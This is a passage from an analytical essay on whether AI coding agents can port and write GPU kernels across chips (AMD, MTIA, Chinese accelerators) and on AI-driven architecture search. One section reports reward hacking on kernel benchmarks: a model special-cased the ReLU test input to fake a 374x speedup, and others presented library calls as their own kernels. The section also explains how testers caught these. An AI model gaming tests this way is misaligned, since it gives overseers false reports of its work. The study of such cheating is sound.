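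Anthropic has an interest in the story because it was selling shares and because AMD is both its supplier and a prospective shareholder. AMD (2026) announced in July that Anthropic would deploy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs and that AMD would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. The two companies are also using Claude to speed up the development of ROCm. Critics cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic will deploy 2 gigawatts of AMD GPUs for Claude* object that such deals are circular, because chip companies fund AI developers that then buy their chips. However, Anthropic was already using the MI355X before the deal, and given the cost, it is unlikely to have ordered gigawatts of chips it could not program just to impress investors.

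I would therefore expect the port to be real but the circumstances to be unusually favourable.

Anthropic's engineers had moved models between chips for years. Semafor's *The tiny chips behind Amazon’s big AI investment* reports that Amazon's chip designers once lent Anthropic an early Trainium chip for a weekend, during which an Anthropic employee found a flaw in its compiler. By early 2025, Anthropic had trained models on both TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, so Claude had working versions of the model to copy from and check its results against.

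The MI355X is also a lot like the chips it was replacing. Tom's Hardware's *AMD announces MI350X and MI355X AI GPUs* (2025) lists it with the same memory bandwidth as Nvidia's B200, 8 trillion bytes per second, and 1.6 times the memory. AMD publishes the source code of its compiler and most of its kernels, which Shan and colleagues consider an advantage now that agents do much of the programming.

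Anthropic will soon have to do another port, because the 2-gigawatt order is for the MI455X. According to Shan and colleagues, that chip's instruction set is completely different from the MI355X's and needs different kernels. Nvidia's Rubin stays close to Blackwell, so customers who stay with AMD may have to rewrite more code this year than those who stay with Nvidia. If Claude can port the whole serving system to the MI455X in days, and the speeds are published, that will be much better evidence than the first port.

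### AMD's shortage of test machines

AMD also uses agents on its own software. Its Hyperloom system profiles a model, rewrites slow kernels and checks the results. AMD says this takes hours, where specialists used to need weeks. The company reports that its latest software runs three language models 3.3 times faster on average than ROCm 7.0 did on the same MI355X chips, and trains models 2.4 times faster. The older software therefore ran those three models at least 3.3 times slower, on average, than the chips allowed.

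Agents did not produce all of that gain. According to the notes to AMD's test, the newer set-up also used later versions of the serving programs, and a different program for one model. Part of the gain therefore came from months of ordinary development by people inside and outside AMD.

Shan and colleagues, who use ROCm daily and report more of its bugs than anyone else, once put AMD's chance of success at zero but now consider it great. They think the main software risk is a lack of GPUs for AMD's own programmers. An engineer used to need a couple of machines for testing, but can now run dozens of agents that each need GPUs to test their code. AMD was adding about 8,000 GPUs for its programmers during 2026, but they would still have less than a tenth as many as Nvidia's developers.

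The shortage already affects quality. New code must pass blocking tests before anyone can add it to vLLM, a widely used serving program. AMD wanted its version of vLLM to have at least 90 per cent as many of these tests as the CUDA version by July. It moved further from that target that month because managers moved test machines elsewhere and the remaining ones were unstable.

Porting a model's kernels cannot overcome some hardware limits, such as how many GPUs are linked closely enough to work on one model together. Nvidia's GB200 racks link 72, while systems built on AMD's MI355X link eight. In an earlier article, SemiAnalysis judged the MI355X uncompetitive with the GB200 racks. AMD's new Helios rack also links 72.

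### DeepSeek and Huawei

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has a different reason to leave Nvidia, because US export controls restrict which Nvidia chips it can buy. The main domestic alternative is Huawei's Ascend line, which has its own software platform. When DeepSeek released its V3.2-Exp model in September 2025, Huawei supported it the same day. DeepSeek published kernels for the model in CUDA and in TileLang, a portable language. It recommended the TileLang versions for research, because they are easier to read, and the CUDA versions for speed. TileLang had therefore not yet replaced CUDA where performance mattered.

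DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has since said that coding agents and TileLang have made AI software easier to develop, according to *英伟达护城河告急* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The article calls TileLang DeepSeek's own language, but researchers at Peking University led its development.

Training has been harder to move than serving. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips, had persistent technical problems even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia for training while keeping Huawei's chips for running the model. The difference makes sense because training runs on thousands of connected chips for weeks, and a fault in one chip or in the software connecting them can stop the whole run.

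### A CUDA-like layer in ten hours

Jeremy Nixon, a former Google Brain researcher, made the boldest claim. He told Business Insider that his company, Infinity, had used agents to rebuild CUDA-like software in about ten hours for the AI inference chips made by the startup d-Matrix. The Next Web repeats the claim. Nixon presents the work as proof that others can now match one of Nvidia's biggest advantages.

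Nobody appears to have checked this claim independently. "CUDA-like" could mean anything from a compiler that handles basic programs to a full set of tuned libraries, and the difference between those two is the factor of 11 on the T4. Nixon also sells the service he is describing. The claim would be more informative if Infinity published the software with a list of the models it runs and how fast each one runs.

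### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia itself uses coding agents to develop CUDA faster and validate it on a larger scale, Ankit Patel, a vice-president there, told Business Insider. He said that developers are using CUDA's libraries more and more, and that running AI models and agents requires ever deeper tuning of the whole system, which favours a company that designs the chips, the network and the software together.

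Other experts partly agree. Bing Xu, who sold an earlier startup to Nvidia and left Nvidia in April 2026, calls verification "the biggest bottleneck" and thinks CUDA has the best tools for it. Chris Lattner, whose company Modular makes software that runs on several firms' chips, thinks the excitement is very overblown. He thinks writing code is a small part of the job compared with tuning it for production, and that agents have few public examples of chip software to learn from.

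Checking a kernel is hard because two correct kernels can give different answers. If a chip keeps only three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Kernels for different chips add numbers in different orders, so testers have to allow some difference, and they can miss a mistake whose effect is smaller than that. Other mistakes appear only with an unusual prompt length or after days of heavy use.

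Although both sides have agents, these should help AMD more than Nvidia on established operators, because AMD's software seems to have more room to improve. On a B200, FlashAttention-4 already reaches 71 per cent of the chip's peak, so even a perfect kernel could be only 1.4 times faster. AMD recently found a 3.3-fold speedup in its own software. Nvidia's lead seems safer in testing and in large training runs, where the scarce resource is thousands of working GPUs rather than programmers.

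### Changing supplier without changing paradigm

In all three cases, the model remained the same transformer after the move. If the claims hold up, Nvidia's customers are less locked in to Nvidia, but they are still just as dependent on chips that favour dense matrix multiplication.

Abraham and Okoli found ten features that GPUs from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple share, including threads that run in lockstep and on-chip memory that the programmer manages. They attribute this to physics, since fetching an instruction takes 10 to 100 times as much energy as one thread's arithmetic. The matrix units accept different block shapes and data layouts, which makes porting laborious, but they all multiply dense blocks. On an AMD chip, a capsule network would still have to wait for each routing round, and a pruned network would still have to fetch scattered weights.

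Switching suppliers can slightly reduce the hardware penalty. The matrix unit's lead over the general circuits is about half as large on AMD's MI300X as on Nvidia's H100. An unusual method that relies on the general circuits is therefore at less of a disadvantage on the AMD chip, and easy porting would let its developers choose the chip where that disadvantage is smallest.

Easier porting could also strengthen the current paradigm. Competition between suppliers makes dense arithmetic cheaper, and a new chip wins customers sooner if their existing models run on it with little work. Shan and colleagues describe the MI455X's instruction set as a clone of the one in Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Triton and TileLang also favor dense models, because programmers using them describe work in rectangular blocks. They make it easier to move a dense model to another chip, but offer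 little help with a program that follows branches through a tree.

If true, the d-Matrix claim would matter most for other paradigms. Makers of unusual chips have repeatedly failed because they lacked compilers and libraries. If agents could write those in days for a chip that few people have programmed, a designer could build hardware for a different kind of AI without first attracting a community of programmers. The ports to AMD are only weak evidence that agents can do this, because the agents started with a similar chip, open-source kernels and a working model.

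## AI agents that write kernels

A new chip or an unusual method usually starts without kernels, and without the kind of existing code that Claude could adapt for AMD. How much AI can reduce the software penalty in these cases depends on whether agents can write correct, fast kernels with little code to copy.

### Meta's TritorX

MTIA is a non-GPU accelerator that Meta designed to run the recommendation models behind Facebook and Instagram. It has a grid of 64 processing elements, each with two small processor cores and circuits for fixed jobs such as dot products. PyTorch has hundreds of operators, and each one needs an MTIA kernel before researchers can freely run new models on the chip. *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes TritorX, which writes these kernels in a version of Triton adapted to MTIA.

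TritorX works on each operator separately:

1. A language model receives the operator's documentation, instructions on the output format and three worked examples. It writes one or more kernels and a Python function that calls them.
2. A linter, which checks code without running it, rejects Triton features that MTIA lacks. It also rejects code that cheats by handing the work to another PyTorch operator.
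3. The system compiles the kernel and runs it on an MTIA chip with a test input.
4. It runs PyTorch's own version of the operator on a CPU with the same input and compares the two results, allowing for rounding. If they agree, it goes on to the next test.
5. After a failure, the model receives a report and tries again. The report may contain a summary of the compiler's log, details of a crash, or some of the wrong numbers next to the right ones.

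Each attempt allows 15 calls to the model, and each operator gets up to three attempts.

The prompt contains no manual for the chip. For instance, MTIA can only access memory in aligned 32-byte steps, and a model that usually writes GPU code has to learn this from error messages. Hammond and colleagues had first tried explaining the hardware in the prompt, but this took a lot of manual work, and documentation tends to lag behind new chips. Relying on error messages works only if the compiler's errors are informative, so someone still has to build a good compiler.

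TritorX produced kernels that passed every test for 481 of 568 operators (84.7 per cent), over 20,000 tests in all. It used open-weight models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Meta's Code World Model. The 481 kernels come from many runs with different settings, while the best single baseline run covered 72.0 per cent of the operators. Pooling the runs is reasonable if the aim is a set of working kernels. With 200 chips, a run was 95 per cent complete within two hours.

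Hammond and colleagues had already excluded 61 operators. Some, including Fourier transforms, need complex numbers, which MTIA doesn't support. Others generate random numbers, which differ between the chip and the CPU, and some had too many tests for the testing system. TritorX covered 76 per cent of all 629 operators, including those excluded. This result would be of little help to a method built on random sampling, as some probabilistic models are.

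The tests also missed some errors. The team recorded the inputs that operators received in four real models, and only 80 to 84 per cent of the relevant kernels passed when tested on them. Another round of feedback raised this to 87 to 100 per cent.

TritorX does not optimize its kernels for speed, and Hammond and colleagues report no speeds. Since one missing operator can stop a whole model, a slow kernel is much better than none. But a simple, correct matrix kernel can be far slower than a tuned one, about 11 times slower on Nvidia's T4. TritorX is good evidence that AI can get models running on an unfamiliar chip, but not that AI can remove the software penalty there.

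Two other systems also optimise for speed. Meta's KernelEvolve (2025) searches through many versions of a kernel and keeps the better ones. Meta reported correct kernels for all 160 PyTorch operators it tried, on Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs and MTIA. AMD's GEAK (2025), which writes Triton kernels for AMD's GPUs, reached up to 63 per cent correctness and speed-ups of up to 2.59 times. The tasks and rules differed, so these results do not show whether KernelEvolve is better than TritorX, which attempted 568 operators.

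### Writing kernels before the chip exists

Hammond and colleagues also ran TritorX on a simulator of a future MTIA generation. A single run covered 73.1 per cent of the operators, about as many as on real chips. The run exposed compiler failures and missing features, which the researchers reported to the engineers designing the chip and its compiler.

A chip's software normally matures only after the chip arrives. If agents write kernels while the chip is being designed, most operators can work from the start. Designers also learn about problems before tape-out. If dozens of kernels fail because the chip lacks some instruction, adding it to the unfinished design is far cheaper than manufacturing another chip. Saving even one year could help a chip for a new paradigm, since earlier neural-network chips became obsolete quickly.

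However, QEMU, the simulator Meta used, reproduces what a chip computes but not how long the computation takes, so it is little help in making kernels fast.

### Speed tests on Nvidia GPUs

Most research on kernel speed uses KernelBench, a set of 250 problems: 100 single operators, 100 short chains of operators and 50 complete networks. *KernelBench* (2025) gave each model one attempt per problem, without feedback. On an Nvidia L40S, the kernels were faster than PyTorch on fewer than 20 per cent of the problems on average.

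Later systems let the model test and revise its kernels. CUDA Agent (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to do this, and reported that the model beat PyTorch's own compiler on at least nine in ten problems at each level of difficulty.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed in *KernelBench-Verified* that such results depend heavily on what the kernels are compared with. They gave seven models five independent attempts at each problem, again without feedback, and counted the fastest correct kernel. On an Nvidia H200, under the usual rules, kernels from the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed. Under stricter rules, the average was 0.88 times, and no model beat PyTorch on average at any level.

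Most of the drop came from one PyTorch setting. By default, PyTorch multiplies KernelBench's 32-bit numbers on the GPU's general circuits. With the setting on, it rounds them to a shorter format, TF32, which the matrix unit accepts, and large matrix products can run up to eight times faster. A generated kernel that used the matrix unit had therefore appeared to beat PyTorch, although any user could have got the same gain with one line of code. On chains of operators, turning on TF32 in PyTorch reduced GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88, and testing with additional hidden inputs reduced it to 0.85. Hidden inputs mattered more for single operators, where they cut the average from 1.37 to 1.17 before TF32 cut it to 0.90.

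Agents can do better than the figure of 0.88 suggests. GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on 53 per cent of the problems. With 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses the matrix unit anyway, it averaged 1.63 on chains of operators. But the comparison favoured GPT-5.5 in one respect, because PyTorch ran its operators one at a time, without the compiler that merges them.

Above all, the models had no feedback. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of feedback using 210 operators on an Nvidia A100. Without it, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced a correct kernel for 41 per cent of the operators with one attempt and 57 per cent with five. With feedback, inside the coding agent Claude Code, the same model produced one for 87 per cent.

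### How agents cheat, and how testers respond

Agents make much of their progress by trying changes that raise their score, but some of these changes are useless. One KernelBench problem is ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. All the test inputs were random numbers between 0 and 1, so the right answer was always the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked whether the input had the shape used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. The kernel passed and was recorded as 374 times faster than PyTorch.

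Zhang and colleagues responded by repeating the tests with the inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. They kept the shape the same, because the ReLU kernel would have worked correctly with any other shape. They also dropped three problems whose correct answer is zero for every input, since a kernel that only writes zeros would solve them. Two language models then examined the 453 kernels that were still faster than PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six, and a manual check found that four were cheating.

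Another trick is to call a ready-made kernel and present the result as new work. Zang and colleagues search the code for forbidden calls, then run the program again with the generated kernel disabled. If the output doesn't change, the generated kernel did not produce it. Their checks caught 13 submissions when models had one attempt and 30 when they had five. A further check with a profiler works only on Nvidia's chips, because the other platforms lack an equivalent tool, so cheating is harder to catch on the chips for which good kernels are scarce.

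Even a kernel written without cheating on its test can slow down or crash the model that uses it. *LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a convolution kernel that was much faster than the original when tested alone but made the whole network slower. Its way of reading memory helped in the test, where the chip had to fetch the input from main memory, but not in the network, where the previous layer had just left the input in the cache. The paper also describes a kernel that reads slightly beyond the end of its data, an error that can go unnoticed in a test and crash a full model. The paper's system accepts a kernel only after measuring it inside the model.

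### Chips from other companies

*MultiKernelBench* (2025) had already tested models on several kinds of chip, but each chip had its own programming language. Zang and colleagues used Triton on every chip to keep the language constant. They tested 110 PyTorch operators on Nvidia's A100, on chips from the Chinese companies Moore Threads, Hygon and Iluvatar CoreX, and on two platforms whose makers asked to remain anonymous. Each operator had a limit of 30 minutes.

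The table shows the percentage of operators solved by Opus 4.6 in a single attempt, by Claude Code using Opus 4.6, and by AutoKernel, an agent specialised in kernels, using the open model GLM-5.0. The speed column shows how fast Claude Code's correct kernels run relative to the platform's own PyTorch operators, where 1 means equal speed.

| Platform | Opus 4.6, one attempt (%) | Claude Code (%) | Claude Code's speed | AutoKernel (%) |
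|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 39 | 92 | 0.86 | 87 |
| Moore Threads | 44 | 93 | 0.80 | 56 |
| Hygon | 37 | 88 | 0.87 | 64 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 38 | 83 | 0.83 | 25 |
| Platform A | 46 | 89 | 0.18 | 53 |
| Platform B | 38 | 96 | 0.89 | 59 |

Opus 4.6 did about as well on the less familiar chips as on Nvidia's, with or without feedback. But Claude Code used 1.3 to 2.1 times as many tokens on the other platforms and took 1.7 to 2 times as long. AutoKernel did far worse on non-Nvidia chips, so success on Nvidia's chips is a poor guide to how a weaker system will do on others.

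Many of the failures came from compilers. Moore Threads' compiler rejects calculations that mix 32-bit and 64-bit integers, and this error appeared 288 times in the records that Zang and colleagues compared. On Iluvatar's platform, a missing feature affected at least 10 of the 110 operators, and the compiler sometimes hung or crashed. An agent can work around such faults, but the vendor could fix them for all users.

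On Platform A, Claude Code's kernels were nearly always correct but ran at less than a fifth of the speed of the platform's own operators, so a software penalty of at least 5.6 remained on average. AutoKernel reached 0.82 of the speed of the platform's own operators on those it solved. It solved fewer operators, and they may have been easier, but the result suggests that some of the slowness of Claude Code's kernels was avoidable.

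Cost is not much of an obstacle. Specialised agents in the study used about 5 million tokens per solved operator on the A100. The whole study used over 15 billion tokens and cost about $20,000, so 5 million tokens cost less than $7 on average. Even if a frontier model cost ten times as much, 500 operators would cost about $35,000.

### Sparse, scientific and recurrent kernels

All the operators in KernelBench come from neural networks. *Making LLMs Optimize Multi-Scenario CUDA Kernels Like Experts* (Han, Guo et al., 2026) introduces MSKernelBench, a more varied set of 50 tasks. It includes eight kernels for multiplying sparse matrices, along with sorting, Fourier transforms, numerical integration and stencils (which update each point of a grid from its neighbours, as in simulations of heat flow). The paper's system, CUDAMaster, uses one agent to plan an improvement, a second to write it,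 a third to choose the compiler settings and a fourth to fix errors. It goes through these steps three times for each task.

With OpenAI's o4-mini, now an old model, CUDAMaster produced correct code for every task in both 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. The code was faster than the starting program in 94 per cent of cases and at least twice as fast in 60 per cent. Each task cost about 27 cents. So agents can write correct kernels for irregular work as well as for dense matrix products.

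It is much less clear how close those kernels come to the best possible speed, because many of the starting programs were deliberately simple. One computes running totals by adding up the whole list again for every entry, so an agent that knows the textbook method will easily beat it. Han and colleagues compared only one sparse kernel with Nvidia's own library, and the agent's kernel was faster. The largest matrix in that test takes up about 5 megabytes and fits in the GPU's cache, whereas the weights of a large pruned network have to be read from main memory. A sparse matrix-vector product with 32-bit values and positions does about two operations for every eight bytes it reads, a ratio that an agent can do little to change.

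Recurrent language models are a more useful test, because they compete with transformers and their main operations are less common. Zeng and colleagues used their agent to optimise ten language models, starting from plain PyTorch code. On an H100, it made two recurrent models, Mamba with 2.8 billion weights and RecurrentGemma with 2 billion, 29 and 11 times faster respectively. It made Llama-2-7B, a transformer, only 2.2 times faster. The plain code for the less common models lost more speed to unoptimised software, and the agent recovered most of that loss. Its Mamba kernels came close to the hand-written ones in several settings and beat them in some.

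The 29-fold gain is due more to the slowness of the original code than to the agent's skill. The unmodified Mamba model took longer on the H100 than on the older, slower A100, so the GPU was probably waiting for the CPU to start thousands of tiny kernels. Merging those kernels is a standard remedy. Mamba's developers have also published their own kernels, which may have been in the language model's training data.

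### What expert designs add

*D2K-BENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents lack good ideas or the skill to carry them out. It used 26 tasks from training and running language models, including attention, mixture-of-experts layers and quantization, for which experts had written fast kernels. Agents worked on each task in two separate runs on Nvidia's B200, with up to 350 turns of writing, testing and profiling. In one run, they also had notes explaining the expert's design, but not the code.

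One of the tasks comes from Muon, a method for updating weights during training. The direct calculation multiplies a large rectangular matrix by a series of smaller square ones and writes out the large matrix each time. According to the notes, one can multiply most of the square matrices together first and use the large matrix only twice. This is an algebraic change rather than a programming trick, much like splitting the text into chunks in Mamba-2.

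The table gives average speeds, where 1 is the speed of the first correct kernels that Anthropic's Fable 5 wrote. A failed task counts as 0.5.

| Kernels written by | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.38 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.31 | 2.01 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1.18 | 1.34 |
| Human experts | 2.33 | – |

Plain PyTorch scored 0.056, so the experts' kernels were about 42 times as fast. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, beat the experts by 15 per cent without seeing the notes. None of the other four models matched the experts, even with the notes. Some of Astra's lead may come from tuning its kernels to the exact sizes in the test, while many of the experts' kernels come from libraries that must serve many users. Still, the best agent now seems able to remove nearly all of the software penalty that human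 specialists can remove for well-known operators on Nvidia's chips.

### Operators with few examples to learn from

None of these studies tested an operator that lacked good public examples. Han and colleagues suspect that success on language-model operators may come from recalling known solutions. But they took their tasks from Nvidia's documentation, common library functions and a website that teaches GPU programming, so a model could recall many of those solutions too.

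The remaining evidence is indirect. Zang and colleagues tried 210 operators on the A100, including 50 from the serving program vLLM. The agents saw how other code calls each operator, but not the CUDA code behind it. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 solved 68 per cent of the vLLM operators, compared with 92 per cent of the ordinary PyTorch operators. Four combinations of agent and model all failed on the same 13 of the 50. Those included a form of attention that stores the KV cache in separate pages. It is complicated but well documented, so complexity is a problem as well as unfamiliarity.

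The expert notes made Astra's kernels 1.24 times faster and Opus 4.8's 1.67 times faster, which gives a rough estimate of how much speed is lost when such knowledge is missing. A method that nobody has worked on has no such notes, and the loss there is probably larger, because even without the notes the models could draw on years of published work about fast attention.

I therefore expect agents to do nearly as well on correctness for an unfamiliar operator as for a familiar one, but noticeably worse on speed. To get a correct kernel, an agent needs a slow version to check against and enough attempts, and a researcher with a new method normally has a slow version already. Capsule routing, for example, takes only a few lines of PyTorch. An agent that wrote a good version instead of a careless one would remove a software penalty of about 6x, by the earlier estimate for Rubin. That might be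 enough to make experiments practical, but the hardware penalty would remain.

It would also be hard to know when the agent had finished optimizing a kernel. Testers can compare a kernel for a familiar operator with an expert's, but for a new operator they would have to rely on a calculated limit such as the roofline. Li and colleagues considered scoring kernels against such a limit but decided against it because agents had rearranged the Muon calculation to run faster than the supposed maximum.

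These tests also require a generated kernel to produce the same outputs as the original operator, apart from rounding. Dao and Gu made the state-space model Mamba-2 fast partly by simplifying its decay rates, which changes its outputs. A kernel-writing agent that made this kind of change would fail the tests, however good the resulting model was.

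## AI systems that search for new model architectures

Some AI systems propose new model architectures rather than only writing kernels. If they could find good designs regardless of which chips those designs suit, the hardware lottery would matter less. But they test their designs on GPUs, and the language models inside them learned mostly from research done on GPUs, so they may also favor designs that run well on GPUs.

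### The search loop

Most of these systems repeat one loop. A language model proposes a design, a program trains a small version of it and scores the result, and the best designs become the starting point for new proposals. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, describe ASI-ARCH, the best-known example. They first published the paper under the title *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. ASI-ARCH tries to improve DeltaNet, a linear-attention model that uses the delta rule. Each round has five steps:

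1. A language model receives one of the ten best designs so far, four others from the top 50, and relevant notes from a collection based on about 100 papers on linear attention. It writes the code for a new layer and explains the idea.
2. Further checks reject designs that repeat an old idea or contain errors, such as letting the model see later tokens.
3. The system trains a network with 20 million weights on a billion tokens. A debugging agent repairs code that crashes, and a monitor stops any run that trains less than half as fast as the baseline.
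4. The score combines, in equal parts, the improvement in training loss, the improvement on standard tests, and a language model's rating of qualities such as efficiency and novelty.
5. Another language model analyses the result and stores its conclusions for later rounds.

ASI-ARCH ran 1,773 of these experiments in about 10,000 GPU-hours, and 1,350 designs did better than DeltaNet. The team then trained about 150 of them with 340 million weights, and 105 did better than both DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet. Finally, the team trained the best five with 1.3 billion weights on 15 billion tokens. The project took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $50,000 at $2.50 an hour.

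### How much better the designs were

The best design averaged 52.0 per cent on 14 tests, compared with 51.0 for DeltaNet and 51.4 for Mamba-2. Xu and colleagues describe this as nearly three times Mamba-2's gain, which is correct but makes a one-point improvement over DeltaNet sound large. The original paper also presented the system as "Artificial Superintelligence for AI research". According to *ASI-ARCH*, a forum post about the paper, the tone was "pure hype", but the system could still be a powerful tool for a small research team. Other readers suspected that the winning designs had scored well by chance.

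When a search keeps the best of many designs, luck may account for much of the winner's lead. If 150 designs were all as good as the baseline and chance moved their scores by a standard deviation of half a point, the best would still appear about 1.3 points better. The results look noisy. Gated DeltaNet scored 0.6 points below plain DeltaNet, mostly because of a single test. The five finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the tests used during the search, but by only 0.29 on six new ones.

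Luck probably does not explain everything, because all 105 designs reached a lower training loss than Gated DeltaNet, and training loss is much less noisy than test scores. But the finalists trained more slowly, at 3,400 to 4,200 tokens per second compared with 5,100 for DeltaNet. In the time a finalist took to process its 15 billion tokens, DeltaNet could have processed 18 to 22 billion. Xu and colleagues compared the models after equal numbers of tokens, so their results do not show which learns more per GPU-hour.

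### AlphaEvolve and Google's matrix circuits

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a similar loop for programs that a computer can check and score. A fast Gemini model proposes many changes, a stronger one proposes fewer but better changes, and the best programs go into the prompts for later rounds.

AlphaEvolve made a matrix multiplication kernel used in Gemini 23 per cent faster by finding a better way to split up large multiplications. This cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent, which implies that the kernel had taken up only about 5 per cent of that time. AlphaEvolve also made a FlashAttention kernel up to 32.5 per cent faster and found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

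AlphaEvolve also changed a chip design by removing unnecessary bits from a TPU circuit that multiplies matrices. After checking that the circuit still worked, Google included the change in a forthcoming TPU. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the company was regularly using the system to design the next generation of TPUs.

The scheduling rule helps any program that runs in Google's data centres, but the other gains make dense neural networks cheaper. AlphaEvolve was free to suggest strange solutions, and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, called one of its circuits counterintuitive. Google nevertheless used AlphaEvolve on the calculations that cost the company most. In the break-even test, this kind of work increases the advantage any alternative needs, although a 1 per cent saving increases it very little.

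### Stronger searches in 2026

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) used 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra, each with a profile from a different scientific field. The streaming algorithms profile, for example, focuses on which questions a summary of limited size must be able to answer. Each copy keeps private notes but shares its results. A scheduler decides which copy proposes the next experiment, favouring those whose ideas have worked recently but also giving chances to those with few attempts.

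The team ran only 80 rounds, with networks of about 150 million weights. The best design adds a second, simpler memory to Gated DeltaNet-2, a recent successor to Gated DeltaNet. At 1.3 billion weights, it beat Gated DeltaNet-2 in language modelling, common-sense reasoning and retrieval. This comparison is fairer than ASI-ARCH's because designs that need more operations per token train on fewer tokens. When Liu and colleagues removed the scientific profiles, the search stopped improving early.

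*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) also found that language models' proposals improved a design quickly, but the gains then levelled off. A conventional automated search starting from that point improved the design further. The paper explains that each proposal is close to an independent guess, so the language model does not systematically test how several choices work together.

*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi et al., 2026) extended the ASI-ARCH loop to training data and learning algorithms. Cleaner data raised average test scores by almost 4 points, about four times the gain from the best new architecture. The architecture results have the same counts and best gain as ASI-ARCH's, so they are not independent confirmation.

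### Evidence that searches inherit the hardware's preferences

An automated search could favor designs that suit GPUs because of how it scores them. If the score rewards quality per GPU-hour, these designs get more training for the same money and tend to win. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) describes a search of this kind, in which every design trains for five minutes and the agent keeps a change only if the result improves. The model that proposes designs could also favor those that suit GPUs, because it has learned far more about methods that people have already made to work on GPUs.

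ASI-ARCH and the system by Liu and colleagues limit how slow a design can be, rather than scoring designs mainly by GPU time. ASI-ARCH stops designs that are more than twice as slow as the baseline, and Liu and colleagues reject any whose training steps take at least 1.2 times as long. Capsule networks, at an estimated 14 times slower than dense matrix products, would fail both tests before anyone measured what they could learn. ASI-ARCH's instructions also require calculation in chunks, which is how researchers made linear attention fit the matrix unit. Liu and colleagues ask for a form that can run in parallel, and they fix the network's depth, width and feed-forward layers.

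There is some evidence that inheritance also occurs through the proposing model. A language model classified the sources of ASI-ARCH's ideas and attributed 52 per cent to human papers, 38 per cent to the system's earlier experiments and 10 per cent to original thinking. Among the 105 winning designs, original thinking accounted for under 7 per cent. These designs relied on gates and convolutions and rarely used unusual parts such as mechanisms borrowed from physics.

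However, Xu and colleagues supplied the papers, all on linear attention or closely related models, and told the system to improve a linear-attention model. The narrow results may reflect that assignment more than the language model's tendencies. The five finalists were also all slower than DeltaNet, which counts against the simplest version of the argument, because a search that strongly favoured GPU-friendly designs would not have picked them. Among designs that met its speed limit, ASI-ARCH mostly rewarded learning per token.

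People have given these searches explicit rules that favor designs suited to the hardware, because slow experiments cost more. It is less clear whether an AI system without such rules would choose similar designs anyway. Running the same search with and without the speed limit would help answer this, but nobody appears to have done so.

### How the score can reverse a ranking

Suppose design A is a dense network and design B is an irregular one. After one unit of computation, A has a loss of 3.5 and B a loss of 3.3, and both losses fall by 0.1 each time the computation doubles. A GPU performs 8 units of computation an hour for A but only 1 for B.

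| Each design receives | Units for A | Loss of A | Units for B | Loss of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 units of computation | 8 | 3.2 | 8 | 3.0 | B |
| One hour on a GPU | 8 | 3.2 | 1 | 3.3 | A |
| One hour on a chip better suited to B | 8 | 3.2 | 4 | 3.1 | B |

B's advantage of 0.2 equals the gain from doubling the number of operations twice, so B needs a quarter of A's operations to reach the same loss. In the break-even test, *a* is therefore 4. B loses on the GPU, where *p* is 8, but wins on the other chip, where *p* is 2.

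Scoring designs by GPU time is right for a company that wants to use one this year. Counting operations is more useful for finding a method that might justify its own chip, but it ignores the energy used to move data, so methods that reuse data poorly score better than they should.

### Simulated chips and designs that fit existing ones

A search can avoid both problems by scoring model designs for chips that do not exist yet. In Computer Architecture Today, Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg suggest that AI systems should propose chips and algorithms together and look for pairs that work well. The search could count each model design's operations and the bytes it moves to and from memory, then use the roofline model to estimate its speed on a chip with any chosen arithmetic rate and memory bandwidth. Language models can also supply chip ideas. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) reports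 a system that generates and ranks more than 250 such ideas a day.

A simulated chip changes a design's score but not the time it takes to find out how well the design learns. The search still has to train B on a real GPU, where 8 units take eight hours instead of one. But it needs to measure each design's loss only once and can then reuse the result for every simulated chip. This is practical for small networks, so an AI developer could remove much of the inheritance by changing the score and accepting slower experiments.

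The other response is to accept the GPU and look for alternatives that fit it, as researchers did with state-space models. An AI system could search for a way to express an unusual method mostly as matrix products, and agents have already found algebraic shortcuts for known kernels. This can work only if the method has such a form, and nobody has found an exact and efficient one for LSTMs or satisfiability solvers.

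Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg mention fast feedforward networks, which replace a large dense layer with a tree of decisions and do only a small part of the layer's computation for each input. A search that required designs to run fast enough on GPUs might reject this idea, and one that could rewrite designs might turn it into something like a mixture-of-experts model. That could be a good commercial result, but it would not show how well the original tree could perform on a chip made for it.

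### The cost of evidence at scale

Even a search with a perfectly neutral score finds only candidates that work well at small scale. Nobody knows their advantage at full scale, the *a* of the break-even test, until someone trains them at or near that scale, as MiniMax found with its hybrid of linear and full attention.

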